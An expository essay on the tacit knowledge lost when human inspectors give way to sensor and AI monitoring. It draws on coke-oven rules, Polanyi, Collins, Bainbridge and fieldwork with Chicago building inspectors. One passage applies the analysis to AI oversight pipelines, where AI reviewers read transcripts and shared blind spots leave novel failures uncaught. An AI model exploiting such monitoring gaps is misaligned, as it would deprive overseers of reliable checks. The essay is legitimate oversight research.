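# What tacit knowledge is lost when human inspectors are replaced by sensor-driven AI monitoring

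## Inspection, tacit knowledge and automated monitoring

An inspector checks whether a factory, a building, a machine or a piece of online content meets a standard, and acts when it does not. Inspectors follow written rules, but they also draw on tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but has not put into words or rules, and perhaps cannot. Fixed, mobile and satellite instruments now do a growing share of the work, and software or an AI model turns their readings into alerts or decisions. What happens to the inspectors' judgment depends on what it consisted of. Coke plants are a useful first example because American rules provide for both a person and instruments to watch the same ovens.

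### A row of coke ovens, on foot and from the fence

Coke is coal baked at high temperature for use in steelmaking. The ovens stand side by side in a long row called a battery. Each has a door at either end, and a door that seals badly leaks raw gas. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Method 303* (2019), a certified observer walks the length of the battery on one side and then the other, looking around the whole edge of each door for smoke. The observer may average no more than four seconds a door and typically takes three, with up to ten extra seconds to write down a leak. At three seconds a door, both sides of a sixty-oven battery take about six minutes. The federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Performance tests and procedures*, require one such run a day.

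It is hard for observers to distinguish oven smoke, which they must count, from water vapour drifting across the site and smoke from spilled coal smouldering on top of the ovens. The method's one written hint about smouldering coal is that its smoke is generally white or grey, in a plume less than a metre long. Observers learn the rest in training. After a classroom course and at least twelve hours of watching a working battery, trainees must show that they can make these distinctions to a panel of three certified observers, each with at least 120 days' experience of reading coke oven emissions. The panel has a checklist, but it applies an unquantified standard of "a high degree of proficiency".

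In 2024 the EPA tightened the limits on leaking doors and, in the same rule, ordered plants to monitor benzene at the property boundary as a stand-in for coke oven emissions generally (Federal Register's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Coke Ovens* (2024) gives both changes). Under eCFR's *Fenceline monitoring provisions*, the owner puts out sampling tubes along the boundary for 14 days, has a laboratory analyse them, and computes

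Δc = highest benzene reading − lowest benzene reading.

Subtracting the lowest reading roughly corrects for benzene that drifts in from elsewhere. The owner then averages Δc over the latest 26 periods, about a year. If the average exceeds 7 micrograms per cubic metre, the owner must look for the cause.

Averaging over a year limits what this monitoring can detect. A fortnight that adds 26 micrograms to Δc raises the annual average by only one. A plant that usually runs at 5 could have a fortnight 52 micrograms above its norm, and the average would rise only to 7. The owner also has up to 50 days after a sampling period ends to begin looking for the source, so gas that escapes on the first day of a period can go 64 days before anyone has to search for where it came from.

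The observer, by contrast, can identify the leaking oven the same day, but watches for only a few minutes a day and can record only visible leaks. The tubes sample through the night and also detect benzene from pipes and tanks that no one inspecting the doors would look at. The inspection method also discards some of what the observer sees, since a faint leak and a heavy one both count as one leaking door.

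A presidential proclamation of November 21, 2025 exempted listed plants, including EES Coke in River Rouge, Michigan, from the fenceline requirement (Federal Register, 2025). The stated reason was that commercially viable technology for complying did not exist.

The Clairton plant near Pittsburgh, the largest coke works in North America, provides both kinds of evidence. Frazier (2026) reports in *US Steel is appealing $2.4 m air pollution fines* that the county health department fined the company in October 2026 for more than 300 violations it had documented in the second half of 2024, including leaks and visible emissions at the ovens. TribLive reported a peak hourly reading of 0.019 parts per million during a breakdown at the plant. At that point, the county knew little about the cause and had inspectors on site looking at the ovens.

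### What people know but do not say

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) had already explained how this is possible. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face and merely relies on the eyes, the chin and the other features. Polanyi said that such a person has "focal" awareness of the whole and "subsidiary" awareness of the parts. He argued that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, which is why a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

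His examples resemble inspection work. Medical students learn symptoms from a textbook, but they cannot use this knowledge until they have practised applying it at the bedside. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of the man walking about, because the cue was in the movement.

Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be made at least partly explicit. Motion studies can identify muscular acts that a skilled person could never have named, though he thought such studies were always incomplete because a learner still has to find the knack of combining the acts. He also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. Interviews with inspectors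 may therefore mislead anyone building a monitor, since a good inspector may be sincere but mistaken about which cues she uses.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought the term "tacit knowledge" lumped together things that have little in common. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divided such knowledge into three kinds, and he explained them again in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers.

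Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could say but does not, perhaps because it is a secret or because they do not realise that anyone else needs it. An example is a coke oven operator's knowledge of why the gas pressure dropped this morning, if nobody has asked about it. EPA procedure captures a little of this knowledge. After the walk, the observer compares the pressure in the main gas pipe with that of the previous 8 to 24 hours and writes down any explanation the operators give for a deviation.

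Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. An inspector who picks out a faint hiss behind the noise of a compressor is using a trained ear, and might struggle to describe the sound. Regulators still rely on this kind of skill. EPA's 2024 oil and gas rule requires inspections by ear, eye and nose at almost all types of site, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Any sign of escaping gas that an inspector notices this way counts as a leak, just as an instrument reading of 500 parts per million does.

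Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community, and Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, stresses that for Collins it belongs to the society more than to any one person. In Collins's example of the master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but how far a loaf may fall short and still pass depends on what people accept. A restaurant inspector who can tell the ordinary mess of a busy lunch from that of a neglected kitchen has learned something similar, and so has a panel that knows what "a high degree of proficiency" looks like.

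Collins held that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge but, as far as anyone can foresee, not the collective kind. This claim bears on what machines can learn. He also said that the three kinds usually occur together. His scheme sorts the components of a skill, so it should not be used to label one inspector "somatic" and another "collective".

### Discretion and the five tasks of inspection

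Inspectors also have discretion over where to look, what to record and what to do about it. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote the standard account of this kind of discretion. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1998) describes street-level bureaucrats as public employees who deal with involuntary clients and have considerable say in how to treat them. Police officers and teachers are the usual examples, and inspectors fit the description. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that such workers in effect make policy, because citizens experience a rule as the official applies it. He also noted that officials are supposed to respond to each case individually, but their workload pushes them to process people in bulk. Piore, in *Sociology, Street-Level Bureaucracy, and the Management of the Public Sector*, applied the idea to the regulation of labour markets,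 where labour inspectors work.

Knowledge and discretion enter an inspection at different points, so it helps to split the job into five tasks.

1. Choosing where to look, also called targeting. A county official quoted in WHYY's *Officials fine U.S. Steel for Clairton emissions from 2018* said that gas could leak from thousands of places at the plant. Residents do some of the choosing too: by the account in Allegheny County Health Department's *Enforcement, Regulations, and Compliance*, inspectors respond to every complaint.
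2. Perceiving: catching the wisp at the top of a door, or the hiss.
3. Interpreting: working out that the wisp is oven gas and not steam, or that several leaks share one cause.
4. Deciding what to do: recording a violation, giving a warning, coming back tomorrow.
5. Dealing with the people inspected: asking the operators what happened, judging the answer, getting a manager to fix the door.

Written procedures can remove discretion from some of these tasks long before sensors are introduced. The coke oven observer has almost no choice of where to look. The method fixes the route and the pace, and an observer on top of the battery may not leave the line for a "closer look" at the gas pipes, except to tell a leak from something else or to get around an obstacle. The method also settles some decisions. An observer who cannot say with reasonable confidence that smoke comes from the filling of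 an oven must leave it out of the count. This leaves the observer with perception and interpretation, which the panel test concentrates on.

### What an automated monitor takes over

Before automated monitoring begins, someone chooses what to measure, such as benzene, vibration or the pixels of a video, and where to put the instrument. These choices fix the targets of monitoring in advance, often for years, and limit what the system can detect. For example, a benzene tube registers benzene around the clock but cannot detect a cracked brick.

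A threshold or a model then turns the reading into a judgment, doing part of the interpretation an inspector would have done. The fenceline rule uses a threshold. Camera systems need a more elaborate method, and early ones had trouble telling smoke from steam, a skill the coke oven panel tests. *Industrial Smoke Detection and Visualization* (2018) describes software that finds smoke in footage of industrial sites. The software saved residents from searching the footage themselves, which took about an hour and a half for each day of video. However, steam and fast-moving shadows caused a large share of its false alarms, and it could not clearly separate white smoke from steam.

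*Project RISE* (2020) instead assembled video clips, 5,090 of them showing smoke, from which a model could learn the difference. Local residents took part in the project. Each clip has a label, which is a human judgment used to train or check a model. Labels can preserve some tacit knowledge, because a model that learns from them can pick up some of what the labellers saw without anyone having to explain how they saw it. This works only for the kinds of scene in the collection.

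An automated alert usually contains little detail because it records only the fields its designers included. A human observer on a coke oven battery may also note where on the door the leak was, where the sun was, or why the inspection walk stopped halfway.

The last step, the response, still involves people. When a plant exceeds the benzene limit, eCFR lists ways to find the cause, including gas cameras, extra sampling, visual inspection and the operators' knowledge of process changes. The instrument does the monitoring, but whoever answers the alarm handles most of the interpretation, the decisions and all of the talking to people. The rule relies on someone at the plant still being able to do this. That is reasonable at coke plants, because the 2024 rule added the tubes and kept the daily walk. Where an instrument replaces the walk, people are called in only after an alarm, and nothing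 prompts them to look for faults that the instrument does not measure.

Developers of AI systems have arrived at a similar arrangement. An AI system that carries out tasks leaves transcripts, written records of what it said and did, and there are too many for any staff to read. Developers therefore check the system's behaviour with an oversight pipeline, a sequence of tests, AI reviewers and people. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads and judges another system's output or transcripts. Sampling rules do the targeting, the reviewer does the perceiving and much of the interpreting, and a person may see only what it flags. This suits known failures, the types that the pipeline was built or trained to find. A novel failure is of a type that no rule, sensor or training example covers, so somebody or something has to notice that a thing is out of place without having been told to look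 for it. Experienced inspectors say they do this. Whether they do, and whether a pipeline can, are questions for both inspection and AI oversight.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models checking as a combination of evidence that non-specialists can read, a checking channel that may become unavailable, and human expertise, part of which disappears without enough practice. The better the channel works, the less incentive an organisation has to pay for the expertise it would need if the channel failed. The framework is theoretical and does not establish how fast real reviewers lose their skills.

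### Three meanings of "lost"

People who say that automation loses tacit knowledge can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

They may mean that nobody has the knowledge any more, as could happen with coke oven inspection. Certifying a new observer takes a panel of three experienced observers, each with at least 120 days of inspections. If the daily walks stopped for a generation, the written method would survive, but no one would be qualified to sit on a panel.

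Tacit knowledge can also be called lost when someone still has it but it no longer reaches the decision. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just put in a central control room and was getting less control than it had expected. Its experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked through the plant. They still knew these signs, but working in the control room kept them from noticing them. Shaw also mentions that Ford is trying to rehire senior engineers because it lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI. Ford can reverse that loss as long as those engineers are available to hire. Both anecdotes come from a keynote address that gives no count of missed faults, so they make the mechanism believable but are little evidence of how common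 it is.

Finally, the supposed knowledge may have been habit or bias all along. Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge does not rule this out, since it includes tradition, inherited practices and prejudgments, and a prejudgment can be wrong. An inspector who distrusts a certain kind of owner for no good reason may feel just as sure as one with a sound hunch. The shock experiments suggest that being unable to explain a hunch is not evidence against it. Agreement among inspectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trainee and all three members of a panel could share the same mistake about steam. Telling knowledge from habit requires comparing inspectors' judgments with evidence that does not come from inspectors, such as a measured leak or a later breakdown.

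## Theoretical reasons automation might miss new kinds of failure

There are four main arguments for expecting automated monitoring to miss failures that inspectors would have noticed, and each has a serious counterargument. The arguments concern what instruments measure, what only people on site know, where a model's training examples come from, and what happens to the skills of the people who remain.

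### Coverage

An instrument, and any software that analyses its readings, can detect only faults that affect those readings. A benzene tube cannot detect a cracked brick, for example, because the crack does not change what the tube measures. Someone has to imagine a type of failure before anyone installs an instrument for it. A human inspector's senses are not limited to faults that someone anticipated, so she may smell hot insulation while looking for leaks.

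Modern software, however, can look for faults without a list of them. An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them. Suppose a pump's vibration usually rises with its temperature. A high temperature with low vibration may be unlike anything in the pump's history, even if each reading is within its limit. The detector raises an alert even though nobody has ever described the fault. Similarly, an inspector can ask a language model to read a transcript and report anything strange.

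Anomaly detection answers only half of the argument. It can catch a new kind of failure that no rule covers, but only if the failure leaves a trace in the data. It also produces false alarms, since most unusual readings are harmless. A detector that flags the oddest 0.1% of 10,000 readings a day produces ten alerts a day whether or not anything is wrong. If staff tire of the alerts and raise the threshold, they lose the faint signals first. The detector will also treat a fault as normal if the fault was already present when its training data was collected.

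### Local knowledge

The argument from local knowledge began as an objection to central economic planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, earns his living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. A count of leaking oven doors does not distinguish a warped door from one that somebody shut badly. Hayek concluded that planners should leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

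Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change. Novel failures often start with a change too, such as a new supplier or a makeshift repair. But Hayek thought local knowledge was not enough, because the "man on the spot" also needs information from elsewhere, which prices supply in a market. Similarly, an inspector at one plant cannot tell that the same valve is failing at six others.

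James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *metis* (cunning) for the practical skill people gain from long experience of similar but never identical situations. His clearest example is the harbour pilot, who takes over from a captain able to navigate any ocean because the pilot knows the tides, sandbars and traffic of that port. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port. Scott also describes an attempt to run machine tools by numerical control, without skilled workers. One operator said the machines could produce only scrap when running automatically. The attempt failed because skilled workers had been adjusting for worn parts and small changes in temperature and material.

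However, local knowledge also makes favouritism easier to hide. An inspector who has dealt with the same manager for ten years can tell a real excuse from an invented one, but may also find it hard to write him up. Outsiders cannot easily tell good judgement from favouritism, because both look like an experienced official using discretion. A benzene tube gives the same reading whoever owns the plant. Scott conceded that guilds and other groups often guard practical knowledge as a monopoly, and he welcomed many cases in which such knowledge disappeared, since nobody needs to light a fire with flint once matches are cheap.

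In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue, in response to Hayek, that AI can extract local know-how from records of experts at work, such as transcripts and eye-tracking data, which a central office can then store and copy. They allow that people may keep an advantage with signals that only someone present can perceive, and in the "long tail" of rare cases with little data, though they expect this advantage to shrink. These exceptions matter here because a new kind of failure has no past examples. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, so AI could make local people more capable by giving them access to it. In inspection, that would mean an inspector on site could draw on the experience of every other plant.

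### Why tacit knowledge can still be automated

Software made of hand-written rules could not easily replace inspectors who cannot state what they know. Machine learning does not need the rules, because it works from labelled examples such as the smoke clips of Project RISE. The model predicts a label for each clip, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the predictions may be good.

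A statistical formula that imitates a person's judgment can be more accurate than the person. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment by Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. People often judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula applies the clinician's own weighting of the scores the same way every time. But Goldberg's formulas contained only the 11 scores, so they could not have used any sign that the test did not measure.

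With enough help, people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words. Kahneman and Klein report that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the results with nurses at a second hospital and built a training course based on the findings.

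Whether a machine can take over an inspector's knowledge depends more on having the relevant signal in the recorded data, and enough labelled examples that resemble future cases, than on whether the knowledge is tacit.

### The supply of labels

Models that learn from inspectors' judgments need inspectors to keep supplying them. If a city stops sending people into restaurants, it stops producing new labels, and its model continues to rely on what inspectors knew in the last year they worked. Burst boilers and sick diners would still provide a few labels without an inspector, but only after the harm that inspection is supposed to prevent has occurred.

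Automation can start to miss failures while inspectors are still at work, once a model chooses which sites they visit. The model scores every site for risk, inspectors visit the high-risk ones, and only those visits produce labels. If the model wrongly scores a dangerous site as safe, nobody goes there, and the next round of training data contains nothing to correct the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from financial auditing, urban policy and content moderation.

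Human targeting also leaves gaps in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people always screen out never appear in the labelled data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) deals with past decisions that depended partly on unrecorded information. For example, an inspector may have chosen a warehouse because of a smell. If the file contains only the building's age and the violation, a model may learn to flag old warehouses without learning anything about the smell.

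Random audits can keep the supply going. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) explains how, for an AI system in which a predictor decides which interactions go ahead and therefore which outcomes it can learn from. If e is the chance that a given type of case goes ahead, then

share of training data ∝ share of all cases × e.

If cases of a certain type are never examined, that type never enters the training data, however common it is. If auditors examine dismissed cases at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the predictor's scores, cases of every type have at least that chance of being examined.

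Efforts to save work can easily break that condition. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes labelling tasks in which an AI model proposes a label with a confidence score, and the human label becomes known only if a person checks the case. Having people check only the low-confidence cases would reduce their work, but it would leave the model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

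Random audits are also slow to find rare problems. Suppose a model dismisses 10,000 sites a year and ten of them have the same novel failure. Auditing 1% of the dismissed sites would reach one of the ten about once every ten years. Auditing 10% would reach about one a year, but it would take 1,000 inspections a year, and the auditor would still have to recognise the problem.

### The work that is left for people

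Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about industrial process control, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the people who remain after automation may not be good at recognising problems. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operators then have to watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does.

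People monitor automated systems poorly because even motivated people cannot pay attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a failure. For instance, if a controller keeps compensating for a slow leak, the readings stay steady until it can no longer compensate.

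Operators who seldom control a process by hand do it badly when they have to take over from automation. When experienced operators adjusted a process by hand, it moved smoothly to its new level, but when inexperienced operators did, it swung back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching screens, a veteran may perform like a novice in an emergency. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also mentioned a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have.

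Inspectors could lose their sense of what is normal in the same way. An inspector who visits sites only after an alarm sees few that are running normally, and so has little to compare an odd one with.

The best reply to Bainbridge's argument is that employers can prevent much of the loss by using the remedies she proposed. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She added that the most successful systems, which need human intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training, so employers have to pay for practice when it seems least necessary. Her paper gives few measurements, and how fast inspectors' skills fade is an empirical question. The effect may also be slow to appear. Friedrichsen, in *AI and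 the ironies of automation*, notes that people who now supervise AI agents usually learned the work by doing it themselves.

### When an inspector's hunch deserves trust

All four arguments assume that inspectors have a skill to lose. Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often right, and Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments were often wrong, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must offer regular cues to what is happening, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback. They did not accept an expert's own confidence as a reliable sign that a judgment is right.

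A mechanic who hears a worn bearing and then opens the machine meets both conditions, since she soon finds out whether she was right. A coke oven observer has fairly regular cues, and a panel corrects him during training, but on an ordinary day there may be nobody to tell him whether the last wisp he saw was steam. A building inspector who approves a doubtful foundation may have retired before anyone learns whether he was right.

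Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Shanteau that found expertise among grain inspectors and livestock judges, but found it among auditors only in some tasks. Auditors could be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. An inspector who distrusts certain owners can make a milder version of this mistake. He visits them more often, finds more violations as a result, and concludes that his instinct was right.

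Inspectors cannot practise on a novel failure, but they can notice that something is out of place, because this requires only familiarity with what is normal. Kahneman and Klein count this ability as a mark of real expertise. An experienced inspector's warning that something looks wrong may therefore be worth heeding, even if her explanation of it is a guess.

According to the same paper, algorithms do better than people when cues are so weak that consistency matters most, or so reliable that people err mainly through lapses of attention. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, algorithms beat clinicians in 63, did about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein also credit algorithms with making bank lending fairer by removing the improper influence of gender and race, which supports the reply about local favours. But they say an algorithm needs an adequate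 list of variables, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A new kind of failure can leave it without any of the three.

Researchers disagree about the value of consistency. Goldberg treats variation in judgment as error, while *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few training schemes, procedures or automated systems would work. Both views can be right about different cases. When two inspectors disagree about a familiar defect, at least one of them is wrong, but it helps if inspectors don't all look in the same place when the defect is unfamiliar.

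### A break-even calculation

Replacing inspectors may still be worthwhile even if they notice some novel failures that sensors miss. In an example with invented numbers, a plant has 50 known failures and 5 novel ones in an average year. Sensors find 95% of the known failures and none of the novel ones, while inspectors find 60% of the known failures and 30% of the novel ones.

| | Failures that occur | Sensors find | Inspectors find |
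|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 47.5 | 30 |
| Novel | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 55 | 47.5 | 31.5 |

Replacing the inspectors means finding 17.5 more known failures and 1.5 fewer novel ones. This reduces total harm only if missing a novel failure does less than about 12 times (17.5 ÷ 1.5) as much harm as missing a known one. A ratio of 12 is plausible, since a known failure usually has a known repair, while a novel one may continue for years before anyone understands it.

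The break-even ratio depends heavily on quantities that are hard to measure. It would rise to 35 if inspectors found only 10% of the novel failures, and fall to about 3 if there were 20 novel failures a year instead of 5. Controlled tests can measure detection rates for known defects but not for novel ones, because testers can't plant a type of defect that nobody has thought of.

The operator's own figures would show only a gain, with recorded failures rising from 31.5 to 47.5 a year. The 1.5 novel failures a year that inspectors used to find would not appear as a loss, because nobody can log a failure they don't detect. A test with planted defects would also omit these novel failures, so sensors would score 95% and inspectors 60%. The missed failures might eventually cause accidents, but investigators could attribute one or two extra accidents a year to bad luck, and might not connect them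 with inspectors who left long before.

The plant could also keep both the sensors and the inspectors. If the two miss known failures independently, inspectors would find 60% of the 2.5 known failures that the sensors missed. They would then add 1.5 known and 1.5 novel failures to what the sensors find, and the plant would have to decide whether finding those three failures was worth the inspectors' wages.

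### Estimating what both methods missed

Running two methods side by side has another advantage, because it allows an estimate of how many failures neither of them found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same capture-recapture calculation works for defects:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each method finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the estimated total.

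Suppose inspectors find 40 defects, sensors find 60, and 20 are on both lists. The sensors found half of the inspectors' 40 defects. If they also found half of all defects, then their 60 are half of the total, and N = 40 × 60 / 20 = 120. The two lists contain 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 different defects, so about 40 remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the sensors are as likely to find a defect the inspectors missed as one the inspectors found. This is often false, because large, obvious defects are easy for both to find, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. Defects that neither method can detect do not affect the estimate. If the plant had another 30 of them, n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same and the estimate would still be 120.

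The method also undercounts in the break-even example. Sensors find 47.5 failures there, inspectors find 31.5, and both find 28.5 if their misses of known failures are independent. The estimated total is 52.5, but the true total is 55. The estimate implies that 2 failures remain unfound, but 4.5 do, and 3.5 of those are novel. The estimate is therefore better treated as a rough minimum. Two AI reviewers with the same blind spots would be worse still. If both flagged the same 50 transcripts and no others, the formula would give a total of 50, implying that nothing was left to find.

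### What each view predicts

If coverage is the main problem, most failures that automated systems miss should be of types that leave no trace in their data, and people outside the system should be the ones who discover them. More instruments of the same kind should help little. If the reply is right, anomaly detectors and AI reviewers with open-ended instructions should find types of failure that nobody listed, without producing more false alarms than staff can handle.

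If the argument from local knowledge is right, replacing inspectors should do the most damage where sites differ and conditions change quickly. If the reply about favours is right, recorded violations should rise most, once instruments are in place, at firms that had long dealt with the same inspector. A regulator could check this second prediction more easily.

The label-supply argument implies that a model's accuracy should decline after inspections stop, and decline faster where conditions change faster. Random audits should slow the decline, at least for failures common enough to appear in the audits. Bainbridge's argument implies a later decline. Performance should stay steady while former inspectors answer the alarms, then worsen as people who never did the job replace them, unless the employer pays for regular practice.

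Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that inspectors' advantage should vary between tasks within the same job and be largest where inspectors quickly learn whether they were right. If the supposed knowledge was mostly habit or bias, removing inspectors should make no difference to accidents, illnesses or measured leaks. Counting detected failures cannot test this, because in the break-even example the count rises by half whether or not the novel failures matter.

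## Fieldwork on what inspectors and moderators do

Rulebooks are a poor guide to how inspectors use their judgment, so a few researchers have watched inspectors at work or questioned them at length. The most detailed of these studies is about housing inspection in Chicago.

### Choosing among violations in Chicago

For *Picking Battles with Buildings*, Bartram (2018) studied the city's building inspectors for more than two years. She worked for eight months as an intern in the Department of Buildings, interviewed 20 inspectors, and rode along with six inspectors to more than 60 inspections. She also observed over 100 cases in housing court and analysed about 983,000 violations that inspectors had recorded between 2006 and 2015. Because people often describe their work differently from how they do it, she compared what inspectors told her in interviews with what they did on site and what they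 finally recorded in the city's database.

Most of the inspectors Bartram studied were former construction workers with over ten years in the job. They responded to complaints from the public about existing homes. Several told her that every building has violations, so an inspector who looks hard enough will always find something. *The Cost of Code Violations* (Bartram, 2019) reports that 710 complaints in one neighbourhood in 2014 led to 5,564 recorded violations.

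At first the inspectors tended to deny that they used discretion. Keith, who had almost 20 years' experience, said a thing is either broken or it isn't. Bartram read the 259 sections of the building code that inspectors had applied over the decade and found they leave a lot to judgment. About 60% of the recorded violations concerned qualities such as sanitation, and the rest concerned things an inspector could measure, such as the height of a wall. One section requires owners to keep interior walls free of holes and cracks. Few old houses would pass if inspectors took that literally, so they have to decide which cracks count as violations.

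Inspectors can be lenient or severe at several stages. They can glance at a building or search it, and record a defect or omit it. They can send the owner a warning notice, which nobody follows up, or refer the case to a hearing, where fines run from $200 to $500 per violation per day. They can also send the owner to housing court, where they advise the judge how much time to allow for repairs. In the 2014 neighbourhood, 47% of inspections produced recorded violations and nothing more, 27% led to a hearing, 13% led to court and 2% ended with no action.

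### An apartment without electricity

Eddie, an inspector for almost 25 years, took Bartram to a six-apartment building in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood, where a tenant had complained about cockroaches and a lack of electricity. The tenant and his wife showed them holes in the walls, clogged drains, sparking outlets and thick orange mould on the ceilings. The back porch was unstable and someone had padlocked the back gate. The landlord had provided no heat the previous winter, and the tenant had gone back into hospital because he could not run his medical machines at home.

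Eddie wrote down 29 violations and sent the case to court. Before leaving, he asked the couple what rent they paid, and they said $750. He said he prayed for landlords to go to "landlord hell", and that the rent determined how hard he prayed.

Little of this inspection required unusual perceptiveness. Eddie went to the building because of a complaint, the tenants showed him most of the defects, and a camera could have recorded the mould. His experience mattered more with the porch and in deciding how severe to be. He could also tell from the rent, which the code does not cover, how much the owner was making from an apartment in that state.

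He was just as clear about when he would do the opposite. If a poor old woman owned a house with broken windows and hanging gutters, he said, he would not write her up as long as the heat and hot water worked and there were two usable exits, because nobody was going to die there. He could state this rule when asked, so in Collins's terms it is relational tacit knowledge. A city could write the rule into an automated system, but it would then have to publicly defend a policy of ignoring violations by owners who seem poor.

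### Clues about buildings and clues about owners

At about 70% of the inspections Bartram watched, inspectors met neither residents nor owners and relied on what they could see.

Some clues concerned the building itself. Eddie slowed his car beside a fire-scorched house with boarded windows and said somebody was living there, because he noticed half-open drapes. Javier, a supervisor, looked for footprints in the snow before entering a vacant building. In old buildings, Bill checked whether the glass in the doors was fire-rated, since landlords often replace a broken pane with ordinary glass. Frank looked for standing water by the basement wall after rain, which suggests trouble with the drains.

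Inspectors also noticed when the information that had sent them was wrong. Malcolm had a complaint about a sharp-edged fence between a family house and a block of 20 apartments. The complaint listed the house's address, but he concluded that the family had complained about the apartments and the operator had written down the wrong address. Javier said that tenants sometimes removed a smoke detector and then reported the landlord for not providing one. He could tell from the spot in the paint where it had hung, although the spot proves only that a detector was once there, not who took it down. An automated system that accepted either complaint as written might have blamed the wrong person.

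Other clues concerned the owner. Mismatched, broken blinds suggested that the landlord hadn't provided any. A new-looking sign with the owner's contact details on an old building suggested that an earlier inspector had ordered it and that the owner had already had a chance to make repairs. Bill saw a working bathtub and light fittings as old as the building and concluded that no owner had spent money there for decades. In one half-finished renovation, Nick took granite countertops and expensive appliances as signs that the owner planned to sell quickly and leave the buyer with the permit problems.

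Bartram argues that inspectors looked for what had caused a building's condition and who was responsible. Earlier sociologists had found people tend to see litter and broken windows as signs of social disorder, especially in poor and minority neighbourhoods. The inspectors more often blamed the owner than the residents, and they made allowances for bad luck. When Nick, one of the inspectors, found large cracks in a garage wall, he decided that something big had hit it. He recorded the damage but did not insist on a repair, because neglect had not caused the damage and he assumed the owner was waiting for an insurance payment.

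Inspectors could also be wrong. Eddie took an open door as a sign of drug dealing, but a tenant had propped it open to move out. Nick judged a porch more favourably because he thought the builders were probably Polish and that Eastern Europeans did good work. Eddie thought he could recognise subsidised private apartments by their clean look. City inspectors do not check the inside of those apartments, so a wrong guess could mean that nobody inspected the inside.

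Eddie found out about the open door because he went in. Usually the inspector drove on to the next address and could not tell whether his first impression had been right. This is a poor setting for learning by Kahneman and Klein's standard. Inspectors who return to check a porch get clear feedback on porches, but much less on their theories about blinds.

### Going easy and going after

The inspectors spoke of "going easy" on some owners and "going after" others. They went easy on homeowners with low or moderate incomes, including people who lived in one apartment of a small building and rented out the others, and went after professional landlords. Malcolm let one elderly owner skip the permits for work on an illegal basement apartment because the man had just lost $600 or $700 a month in rent from it. At a larger building with bedbugs, he told Bartram that he would not normally write up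 some loose outside wires, but he did so because he thought this landlord deserved it.

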